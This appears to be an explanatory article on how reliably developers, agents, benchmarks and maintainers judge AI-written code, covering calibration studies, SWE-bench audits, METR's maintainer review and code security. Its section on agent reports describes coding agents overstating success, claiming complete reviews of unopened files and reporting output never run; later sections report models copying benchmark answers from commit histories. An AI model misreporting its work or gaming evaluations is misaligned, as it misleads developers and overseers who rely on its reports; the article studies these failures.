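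Most examples also came with a comment explaining the assertion in plain English. The researchers had predicted that comments would help, but even exact ones did not significantly improve accuracy. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions seemed to reduce accuracy. Participants who read them judged 54% of assertions correctly, against 63% for those who saw no comment, but reported higher confidence (4.25 against 3.99). The evidence for the rise in confidence is stronger than for the drop in accuracy. The drop was statistically significant only in comparison with exact comments, and then narrowly.

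The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the functions were only a few lines long. The researchers also chose functions for which these models had produced both a correct assertion and a plausible wrong one, so wrong assertions were much more common than they would be in ordinary work with a current model. Kaufman and Murali argue that their results should still apply to newer models because they tested people's understanding. This is partly convincing because people still read code in the same way, but a better model makes fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to see.

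### Why faulty code looks right

People test the inputs they have thought of, like the developer who tried the invoice export on one customer. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) describes an experiment with an editor that displays a program's values as it runs. Three participants accepted a mostly correct suggestion that contained a bug, and all three had examined too little of what the code did. None of them had the live display, but there were too few cases to show that the display made a difference.

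Checks are often just as brief outside the laboratory. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 scientists' accounts of a task they had done with AI in or before the summer of 2025. Of these scientists, 53% mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Some may have done more than they mentioned, and scientists are not typical software developers. The scientists' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the method they described, but it was higher when they had more confidence in the tool and in themselves. If this holds more widely, colleagues can infer little about how a developer checked code from how sure she says she is that it works.

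Missing requirements are hard to notice because code can look complete without them. In the experiment by Onagh and Nayebi, the first group's programs failed 93% of the hidden tests for invariants, compared with 31% for the group with the detailed template. Developers can spot an omission more easily when they can compare the code with a list. The developers who thought aloud in Kaufman and Murali's study did well on assertions they could check clause by clause against the function's description. One immediately noticed that an assertion left out the requirement that all the numbers be integers. The fault in the close-numbers assertion is harder to find this way because the clause is there but means something slightly different.

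Sometimes a developer has not decided exactly what the code should do. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a request for a function that recognises lowercase words joined by an underscore. A model may write code that accepts "aa_bb_cc" when the developer wanted exactly two words. The paper's tool asks the developer about such examples before showing any code. With the tool, 15 programmers were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly, and they found the work less tiring. The tool can only help if one of its questions covers the missing rule and the developer knows the answer.

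Developers may not be able to judge code in languages or areas they don't know well, yet some of them trust agents most with that code. In an interview for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), one developer described releasing a feature in Go, a programming language they had started learning within the past month. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," the developer said, adding that every line had looked legitimate.

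Explanations can also persuade people of wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people use an AI system to answer factual questions, and found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The experiment did not involve code, but the higher confidence that Kaufman and Murali found with incomplete comments fits the same pattern. Coding agents usually explain their changes in fluent prose, so developers often read an explanation supporting the code before they read the code.

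Programmers do not always think highly of their own judgement. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) surveyed 33 students who had just built applications with coding agents in autumn 2026. Only 36% believed they could assess whether generated code is correct, while 61% believed they could write instructions that lead an agent to the result they want. The researchers did not compare these answers with how well the students judged code, so it is unclear whether the students who doubted their ability were right.

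### When an agent reports that it has finished

A developer who uses a coding agent often reads the agent's summary of its work before she looks at the code. If she accepts the summary without checking it, her impression of the code is only as accurate as the summary.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents judge AI-written code. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of substantial changes to real software projects, and the researchers used automated tests to determine which attempts succeeded. A separate agent running on the same model then read each finished change and estimated the probability that it was correct. It could explore the project but not run the code. In another version, the researchers told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

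| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate after ordinary review | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

After an ordinary review, the agents' calibration gaps ranged from 34 to 55 points, larger than any group's in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the agents estimated the chance that a difficult change would pass everything the benchmark required, while the people estimated a percentage of tests.

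The agents were also bad at telling good changes from bad ones. Given one successful and one failed change by the same model, an agent rated the successful one higher 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of being correct to a one-line fix that in fact failed. An agent told to find problems noticed that a later step would still drop the data the fix was supposed to add, and estimated 25%.

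Looking for bugs affected the three models' estimates differently. With GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad changes, so the reviewer was more pessimistic but no better at finding failures. With the other two, estimates fell further for bad changes, but this could be chance because there were only 22 to 35 successes per model.

Agreement between models doesn't offer much reassurance either. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. But when Kaddour and colleagues asked the three models to predict their success before starting, all three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right, mostly because the models predicted success and then failed.

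These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and their successors solve more tasks, but recent studies still find many unreliable reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one conversation, a developer asked an agent to repair a database whose tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code had discarded every instruction for creating a table. Each instruction began with a comment, which caused the code to discard it.

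That agent had changed the code and was wrong only about the effect. In a separate set of 339 claims that developers challenged and agents then admitted were wrong, 69% overstated success in some way. Because developers caught all of these, errors that are harder to notice are probably under-represented. The 37% also doesn't measure how often code was broken, since a report can misdescribe one detail of work that is otherwise fine.

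Developers increasingly ask agents to review code too, and these reviews can be less thorough than they appear. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviewing collections of files small enough for each model to read in full. In 68% of runs, the agent did not open every file. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it, so the share of incomplete reviews would be higher under a stricter definition. In 80% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed the review was complete or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

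An agent's admission of failure seems more trustworthy than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents built other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of what they had done. The records did not support nine of the reports, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required output, although it had never run the final version. None of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records.

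### Confidence estimates that work better

Some automated methods estimate an agent's success much more accurately than the agent's own statements do. A method in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) uses records of earlier attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of tasks from real projects, it rated a successful attempt above a failed one 78% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. A method in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses the model's internal activity. Its estimates were off by about 3 percentage points on average for an older, fairly small open model writing Python.

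A method with a small average error can still be useless, however, for deciding which program to check. The model solved 51% of the Python tasks, so a method that gave every attempt a 51% chance of success would have almost no calibration error but couldn't distinguish successes from failures. One of the simpler methods in the same comparison came close to this. It was off by about 2 points on average but rated a success above a failure only 56% of the time. The method based on internal activity did so 71% of the time, which made it more useful despite its slightly larger average error.

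Checking a report against the record of what the agent did may be easier than predicting whether the code works. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this with GPT-6 Astra. It scored 93% on a measure that weights recognising faithful and unfaithful reports equally. The same model scored about 80% when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. But the code can be wrong even when the report is faithful. If an agent truthfully reported that the invoice export ran and passed five tests, there would be no false claim for the detector to flag, but the export could still fail on a customer name containing a comma.

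## What passing a coding benchmark shows, and whether maintainers would accept the code

AI companies publish scores with each new model, many of them from coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatic grading. Like an agent's own test results, these scores depend on which tests someone wrote. A benchmark score is stronger evidence than a developer's impression, because the model can't see the tests and nobody has to guess how it did. But audits in 2026 found serious faults in two of the best-known benchmarks, and maintainers who reviewed code that had passed one of them rejected much of it.

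### How a benchmark grades a change

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, set the pattern for many later benchmarks. Each of its tasks reconstructs a problem that an open-source project has already solved. Brand and Denain explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) that the benchmark's creators looked for pull requests that maintainers had merged and that also changed the project's tests. From each one they took the issue (the written report of the problem), the project's code before the fix, the human fix and the accompanying tests.

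The model receives only the issue and the old code. It works through a scaffold, software that lets it search the project, edit files and run commands. It then submits one patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second group already pass and should keep passing, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

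Suppose the invoice export became a benchmark task. The issue is a request to let customers download their invoices. A hidden test logs in as Northside Bakery, requests the export and compares the file with the bakery's four invoices. It fails on the old code, which has no export. Other tests check that customers can still log in and view invoices on screen. The agent's code passes all of them, so the task counts as solved, even though the export mangles names that contain commas, exposes other customers' invoices and repeats the same formatting code three times.

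Developers write such tests to check their own change, and have no reason to anticipate every mistake someone else might make. SWE-bench Verified, a later selection of 500 tasks, also runs only the test files that the original developer changed. Brand and Denain cite researchers who ran a project's whole test suite and found that some AI-written patches had broken other things.

Tests of behaviour cannot detect the three copies of the formatting code, because the program would behave the same with one copy. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) therefore treats passing the tests as a necessary first step but not a complete basis for judging a patch. Some specialised benchmarks test for security holes or require agents to extend code they wrote earlier.

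Most of the tasks are also small. The engineers who checked SWE-bench Verified estimated that 39% of its tasks would take somebody familiar with the code less than 15 minutes, and another 52% less than an hour. Every task is in Python, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. The score also depends on the scaffold, and a custom one raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 62.3% to 70.2%. A high score therefore shows that a model, with a particular scaffold, can make small, clearly described repairs to well-known Python projects. Work on a private billing system with its own unwritten rules may be harder.

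### Why OpenAI gave up on two benchmarks

OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 original SWE-bench tasks, kept the 500 that seemed fair, and published them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The benchmark was a standard measure of progress for over a year. By early 2026, though, the best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

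OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

That percentage applies to tasks on which a strong model struggled, where one would expect to find faulty tests. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, which is still more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 after checking 40 difficult tasks by hand. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

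OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted less than five months. The best models' score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to July 8, 2026.

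Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to find fault. The 80.3% matches the score that The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives for a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% at the time. However, somebody outside the company reached a similar conclusion. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the full set in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. That count excludes tasks that are too easy to pass, so it should be lower than OpenAI's.

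### Which way a faulty task pushes the score

OpenAI sorts the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro into four categories. Three of them make models look worse than they are, and one makes them look better.

Overly strict tests require details that are missing from the task description. OpenAI's earlier audit gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request to add type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds, to the tool's diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue. A model that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail the tests immediately.

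An underspecified prompt leaves out whole requirements that the tests enforce and that a reader couldn't reasonably infer. One SWE-bench Verified task describes a single fault in a function from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original pull request had fixed three faults, and its tests covered all three. Models often repaired the described fault but failed on the other two, so the score again comes out too low. Onagh and Nayebi's hidden tests also enforced unstated rules, but a thoughtful person might have guessed those.

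Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete code passes and the score comes out too high. The invoice task above has this fault because it tests only one simple customer. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main problem OpenAI's engineers named most often was low coverage, while the AI-assisted review's figure was 4.1%. Low coverage may be the most under-reported of the four faults, because a test that wrongly passes bad code produces no puzzling failure for anyone to investigate. The audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on tasks that a model had often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding tests that were too easy.

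Finally, a misleading prompt points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. If the invoice issue specified semicolons between columns but the tests required commas, a model that followed the instructions would fail. Such prompts also make scores too low, especially for the models that follow instructions most closely.

The true abilities of the best models were not necessarily higher than their scores, because a score of 80.3% must include some broken tasks. By the engineers' count, 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so a model that solved all of them would still need another 14.4 points from broken ones. Roughly 9 of those points could come from tasks whose tests had low coverage. The rest must come from tasks where the model met a requirement that the prompt had left out or got wrong.

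A model might do this by a lucky guess, since function names often follow a project's conventions, or its training data might have included the answer. The projects in these benchmarks are public, so their code, including the fixes, can end up in that data. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and got each to reproduce details of a fix or of a task's wording from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not mentioned in the issue. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1.

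OpenAI found less of this memorisation on SWE-bench Pro, but some models could look up the answers there. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the original setup restored the files to their old state but left the full history where the agent could read it. The Center's version removes the history and blocks access to GitHub.

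These faults also affect some of the evidence on overconfident agents. Kaddour and colleagues used tests from SWE-bench Pro to decide whether an agent's change had succeeded. If strict tests rejected some correct changes, the agents that rated those changes highly were right, and the true calibration gaps were smaller than the reported 34 to 55 points.

### Asking maintainers to review code that passed

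Better tests would make the scores more accurate, but they still wouldn't show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) describes an experiment in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two of them maintained the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. All but 31 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests.

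METR put each change into a private copy of the project on GitHub, so the maintainers could review it much like any other pull request. METR did not tell them who or what had written the code. The maintainers either accepted the change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the change was to something they could merge.

METR also slipped in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. This doesn't mean that a third of the code in these projects is bad, since they rated the average human fix as 90% of the way to being acceptable. Reviewers disagree about the last details, and a reviewer who sends back a third of the changes that a project once merged will probably send back some good AI-written changes too. METR therefore measured each model against the human fixes. If maintainers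 accept 34% of a model's changes, then

*adjusted acceptance = 34% / 68% = 50%*

The test scores need no such adjustment, because all the human fixes pass the tests.

Averaged over the five models, adjusted acceptance was 24.2 points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The averages behind these gaps follow from a little algebra. If *m* is the percentage of tasks on which maintainers accepted the model's change, the adjustment raised it by 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7 points, so

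*m* / 0.68 − *m* = 10.7, and *m* ≈ 23

Out of 100 attempts, about 58 passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23, or about 33 after adjusting for their strictness. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

This adjustment is uncertain because it depends on 47 reviews of human fixes. With a sample of that size, the true acceptance rate for human fixes could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes from their project's history and judged them more leniently. If so, the 68% is too high, and dividing by it makes the adjusted acceptance rate for AI-written code too low.

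METR made another assumption that worked against the models, which was that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failed changes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a maintainer would accept a change that the tests had rejected. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that many tests in the same benchmark reject correct code. The difference may be partly explained by changes that are correct but not good enough to merge. But METR did not choose the 31 changes at random, and if OpenAI is right, the real gap is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

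### Why the maintainers said no

Maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a change: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. How often each reason applied varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more changes that passed the tests without, in the maintainers' judgment, properly fixing the problem. They accepted hardly any more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many of Claude Opus 4's changes now passed the tests, but maintainers rejected them for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

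METR also converted the results into task lengths. For each model, it estimated how long a human would take to do a task that the model had a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Task length at 50% success, judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
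| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The estimates in minutes are rough because nearly all the tasks were short and METR had to extrapolate. Still, GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its code did much worse in the maintainers' reviews.

A complaint about style may not bother a developer who only wants a working export button. Rejections for faulty behaviour are more serious, because a maintainer thought the code didn't work even though it had passed the tests. Some of those judgments may have been wrong. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' automatic checks, which no longer worked on such old versions of the code, so they relied more on reading, and programmers make many mistakes when they judge code by reading it. But the maintainers knew their projects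 far better than the participants in Kaufman and Murali's experiment knew the functions they saw.

METR lists the missing checks among several limits of its study. It used one benchmark and one scaffold, and the adjusted gap varied considerably between projects: it was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI-written code because real projects often require tests. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

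METR most emphasizes that the agents had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. For these reasons, METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. This caveat matters for judging how useful agents are, but a single attempt without feedback is the right test for the narrower question of whether an agent got a feature right on the first try.

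### Weak signs of a widening gap

Over the period METR covered, adjusted acceptance rose by 9.6 points a year less than test scores did. METR calls this only suggestive. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the leading model on this benchmark at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, maintainers' acceptance rose faster than test scores.

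The blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* fitted several curves to METR's acceptance rates, found that a flat line predicted them best, and concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five data points are too few to support that conclusion, and one of them, GPT-5, has a low acceptance rate that pulls the later results down. The author concedes that the choice of models may explain part of the pattern.

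According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, drew a different lesson from it, pointing out that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall soon disappears. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 50-minute task length judged by tests is about six times the 8 minutes judged by maintainers, a gap of a little over two and a half doublings. At Becker's pace, maintainers would be accepting half of the 50-minute tasks within 8 to 16 months of that model's release, or between mid-2026 and early 2027. But the task length judged by tests would also have grown by then, so test scores could still overstate what each new model can do, even as maintainers accepted more of its code.

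### What happens to agents' pull requests in real projects

Outside experiments, projects merge most of the AI-written code in some samples. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for pull requests labeled "Generated with Claude Code" from the tool's first nine weeks (February 24 to April 30, 2025). For each, they looked for one that the same person had submitted to the same project without the agent. This gave them 567 of each kind, from 157 projects.

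| | With Claude Code | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Share of merged changes that nobody revised | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |

Claude Code's pull requests had a merge rate of 83.8%, while maintainers accepted about 23 of every 100 attempts in METR's results. Much of this difference disappears when we count only pull requests merged without revision, which is a fairer comparison because METR's agents could not revise anything. That share is 83.8% × 54.9% = 46% for Claude Code and 53% for the developers' other work. Nearly half of the revised pull requests needed a bug fixed.

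The developers also chose which tasks to give the agent. Before anyone else saw the code, they could correct the agent as it worked and discard a bad result without opening a pull request. METR's maintainers, by contrast, saw everything that passed the tests.

A merge rate above 80% doesn't require an agent that gets things right 80% of the time, because developers can discard bad changes before opening pull requests. Suppose that developers ask an agent for 100 changes and that 23 are acceptable as they stand, as in METR's averages. The developers discard 50 of the bad ones and open pull requests for the other 50 changes. The projects merge 23 unchanged, merge 19 after revisions and close 8. The merge rate is then 42 / 50 = 84%, and 23 of the 42 merged changes, or 55%, needed no revision. Watanabe and colleagues found almost exactly these figures, but the developers in their study worked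 on different tasks from METR's, and nobody knows how many attempts they discarded.

It's also unclear how carefully anyone read these pull requests. Half of the merges happened within about 75 minutes, which suggests brief reviews, and some developers may have merged their own work. The invoice export could also have been merged with little or no independent review.

Watanabe and colleagues also conclude that projects rejected agents' pull requests mostly because of context, such as someone having solved the problem differently, and seldom because the code was flawed. The evidence for this is thin, because 59 of the 92 rejected pull requests were closed without explanation. Later research surveyed in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found different causes depending on which rejections it examined. In a hand-checked sample of rejections, the most common causes were abandoned reviews,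 duplicates and failing builds or tests. Among rejected pull requests that reviewers had commented on, an automated analysis found mostly functional failures.

### How much a merge rate depends on the project

Larger collections of pull requests have lower merge rates, and the rates differ widely between agents. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents. Projects merged 71% of them, but almost two thirds of the pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex. Without Codex, the rate is 51%. In the table, the percentage for Codex and the number of pull requests for Claude Code are derived from the paper's other figures.

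| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43% |

Claude Code's 59% is far below the 83.8% in the earlier study by Watanabe and colleagues. One likely reason is that they kept only people who had also submitted their own work to the same project, dropping 176 of Claude Code's pull requests because they couldn't find enough matching human ones. That requirement would have removed many newcomers, whose changes maintainers may be less inclined to accept.

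The table is a poor guide to which agent writes the best code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared the same five agents and found that Claude's pull requests were significantly more likely to be merged than Cursor's, the reverse of their order in the table. People also use the agents for different jobs and in different projects, and larger changes are less likely to be accepted whoever writes them.

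Acceptance also varies with a project's history with the agent. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make programs run faster. Projects that had never dealt with a particular agent accepted 37% of its fixes, while those that had merged at least 20 of its pull requests accepted 70%. Agents may do better work in projects that suit them. Maintainers who have used an agent for months may have learned what to ask of it, and some may have stopped checking its work closely.

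A comparison in the same paper of 111 Copilot fixes that maintainers merged or closed without comment lends some support to that last possibility. The merged and rejected fixes were similar in size, in the length of their descriptions and in the claims those descriptions made. But the merged fixes came from projects that had accepted a median of 13 earlier Copilot pull requests, compared with 1.5 for the rejected ones. The merged fixes also deleted proportionally more old code, so the changes themselves differed somewhat. Even so, a merge seems to reflect a project's attitude to agents as well as the quality of the code, so a colleague's approval may be weaker evidence of quality in a team that is enthusiastic about agents.

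### What laboratories report in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without listing SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro among its coding results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 74.1% on DeepSWE and 63.9% on a private set of database migrations. It also reports two scores on FrontierCode, which is designed to measure whether a maintainer would merge the code. Laboratories also make claims without scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have completed, which is the kind of developer impression that benchmark results are supposed to check.

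FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each. They also listed their criteria for a solution. Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that misses any of these scores zero because the maintainers would refuse to merge it. A solution that meets every blocker earns points for the remaining criteria, such as readability. Hidden tests check behaviour, and other checks confirm that the agent's own tests fail on the old code and that the change leaves unrelated files alone. A language model judges style and design.

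In one task, the agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout the project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but sent the other lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so the solution would have passed an ordinary test of the program's output. But if somebody later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had decided that this problem should block acceptance, so the solution failed.

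The first scores were far below those on SWE-bench Pro. Those for Claude Fable 5 come from The Decoder.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierCode, 50 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 4.7% |

The difference between the columns doesn't measure the share of working code that maintainers would refuse. The 50 tasks were the hardest in the set, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150. Giving a zero for a missed blocker is also harsher than most reviews. A real maintainer would probably have asked for the warning to be tidied up and then merged the code.

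By September the leading models were doing considerably better, although on a revised version of the benchmark. On the 100 hardest tasks of FrontierCode 1.1, OpenAI lists 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 53.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 53.4% for Claude Opus 5. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that these are average scores, not pass rates. A failed solution scores zero and a passing one at most 100%, so the pass rate can't be lower than the average score. At least 53% of these models' attempts therefore met every blocker, on tasks Cognition had selected for difficulty. In METR's experiment, maintainers had accepted about 23% of attempts at mostly simple repairs.

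The two results are not strictly comparable, because FrontierCode applies maintainers' written criteria automatically and no maintainer reviews the individual solutions. OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra extra instructions for this benchmark, telling it to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code and avoid unnecessary complexity, with "clean, mergeable code" as the goal. METR had expected such instructions to help, and any developer can write them, but OpenAI does not report a score without them.

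As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated METR's experiment, with live maintainers and unlabelled human changes, on models released in 2026. FrontierCode suggests that current models satisfy maintainers much more often than 2025 models did, but that in a large minority of attempts at difficult changes, the best of them still miss something a maintainer would insist on.

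## Security flaws in code that works

A code change can pass its tests, satisfy a maintainer and still contain a security flaw. Users are less likely to notice such a flaw than any other fault, because the program behaves normally until someone sends it input its author did not expect.

When the invoice export garbles an amount, a customer complains. The missing permission check gives nobody a reason to complain. In simplified form, the agent's code looks like this:

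```
def export(request):
    return make_csv(request.customer_number)
```

It accepts whatever customer number arrives with the request. A developer who knows about the hole can close it with two more lines:

```
def export(request):
    if request.customer_number != request.user.customer_number:
        return refuse()
    return make_csv(request.customer_number)
```

The extra lines don't suit every firm. An outside accountant who keeps the books for several customers needs all of their invoices, but the repaired export would block her. Someone has to decide who may see what before a person or an AI can write the right check.

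Testing a program on more examples helps less with security than with correctness. If a program mishandles one in a million possible requests, its customers may never send such a request, but an attacker looks for one and needs to find it only once.

### Two experiments from 2022

When coding assistants were new, two groups of researchers tested whether people who used them wrote less secure code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) also asked participants how secure they believed their code was. The 47 participants, 85% of them students, had up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. The researchers randomly gave 33 of them an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model and not the later coding agent of the same name. The other 14 worked without AI, and everyone could search the web.

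The table gives the share of each group whose answer had no security mistakes. Code that didn't run counts as not secure.

| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

In the folder task, the assistant often wrote code that checked whether the requested file path began with the permitted folder's name. This check works for ordinary file names, but a path can begin in the permitted folder and then lead back out, because two dots in a path mean "the folder above". Participants who got this right tended either to know already that a program must work out where a path leads before checking it, or to find this on the web. Participants with an assistant may have searched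 the web less.

On all five tasks, participants with AI rated their answers as more secure, on average, than those without it did. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, those with AI gave its security an average rating of 3.5, compared with 2.0 for those without. Participants with insecure answers also trusted the assistant more. On the folder task, they rated their trust in it at 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. One participant asked the assistant for code to sign messages, added a missing import, and wrote tests to check that the code worked. The code passed and the participant submitted it, but it was insecure.

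The evidence that AI made the code itself less secure is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The group without AI had only 14 people, so one person changes a percentage by 7 points. When the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds and the number of comparisons, the assistant's effect was not statistically significant on any single task. For all tasks together, the p-value was 0.056, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper's text and results table also disagree about the database task. In the text, 7% of answers without AI were vulnerable, significantly below the 36% with AI. In the table, the figure without AI is 21%, which is three people instead of one. With three, the difference could easily be due to chance.

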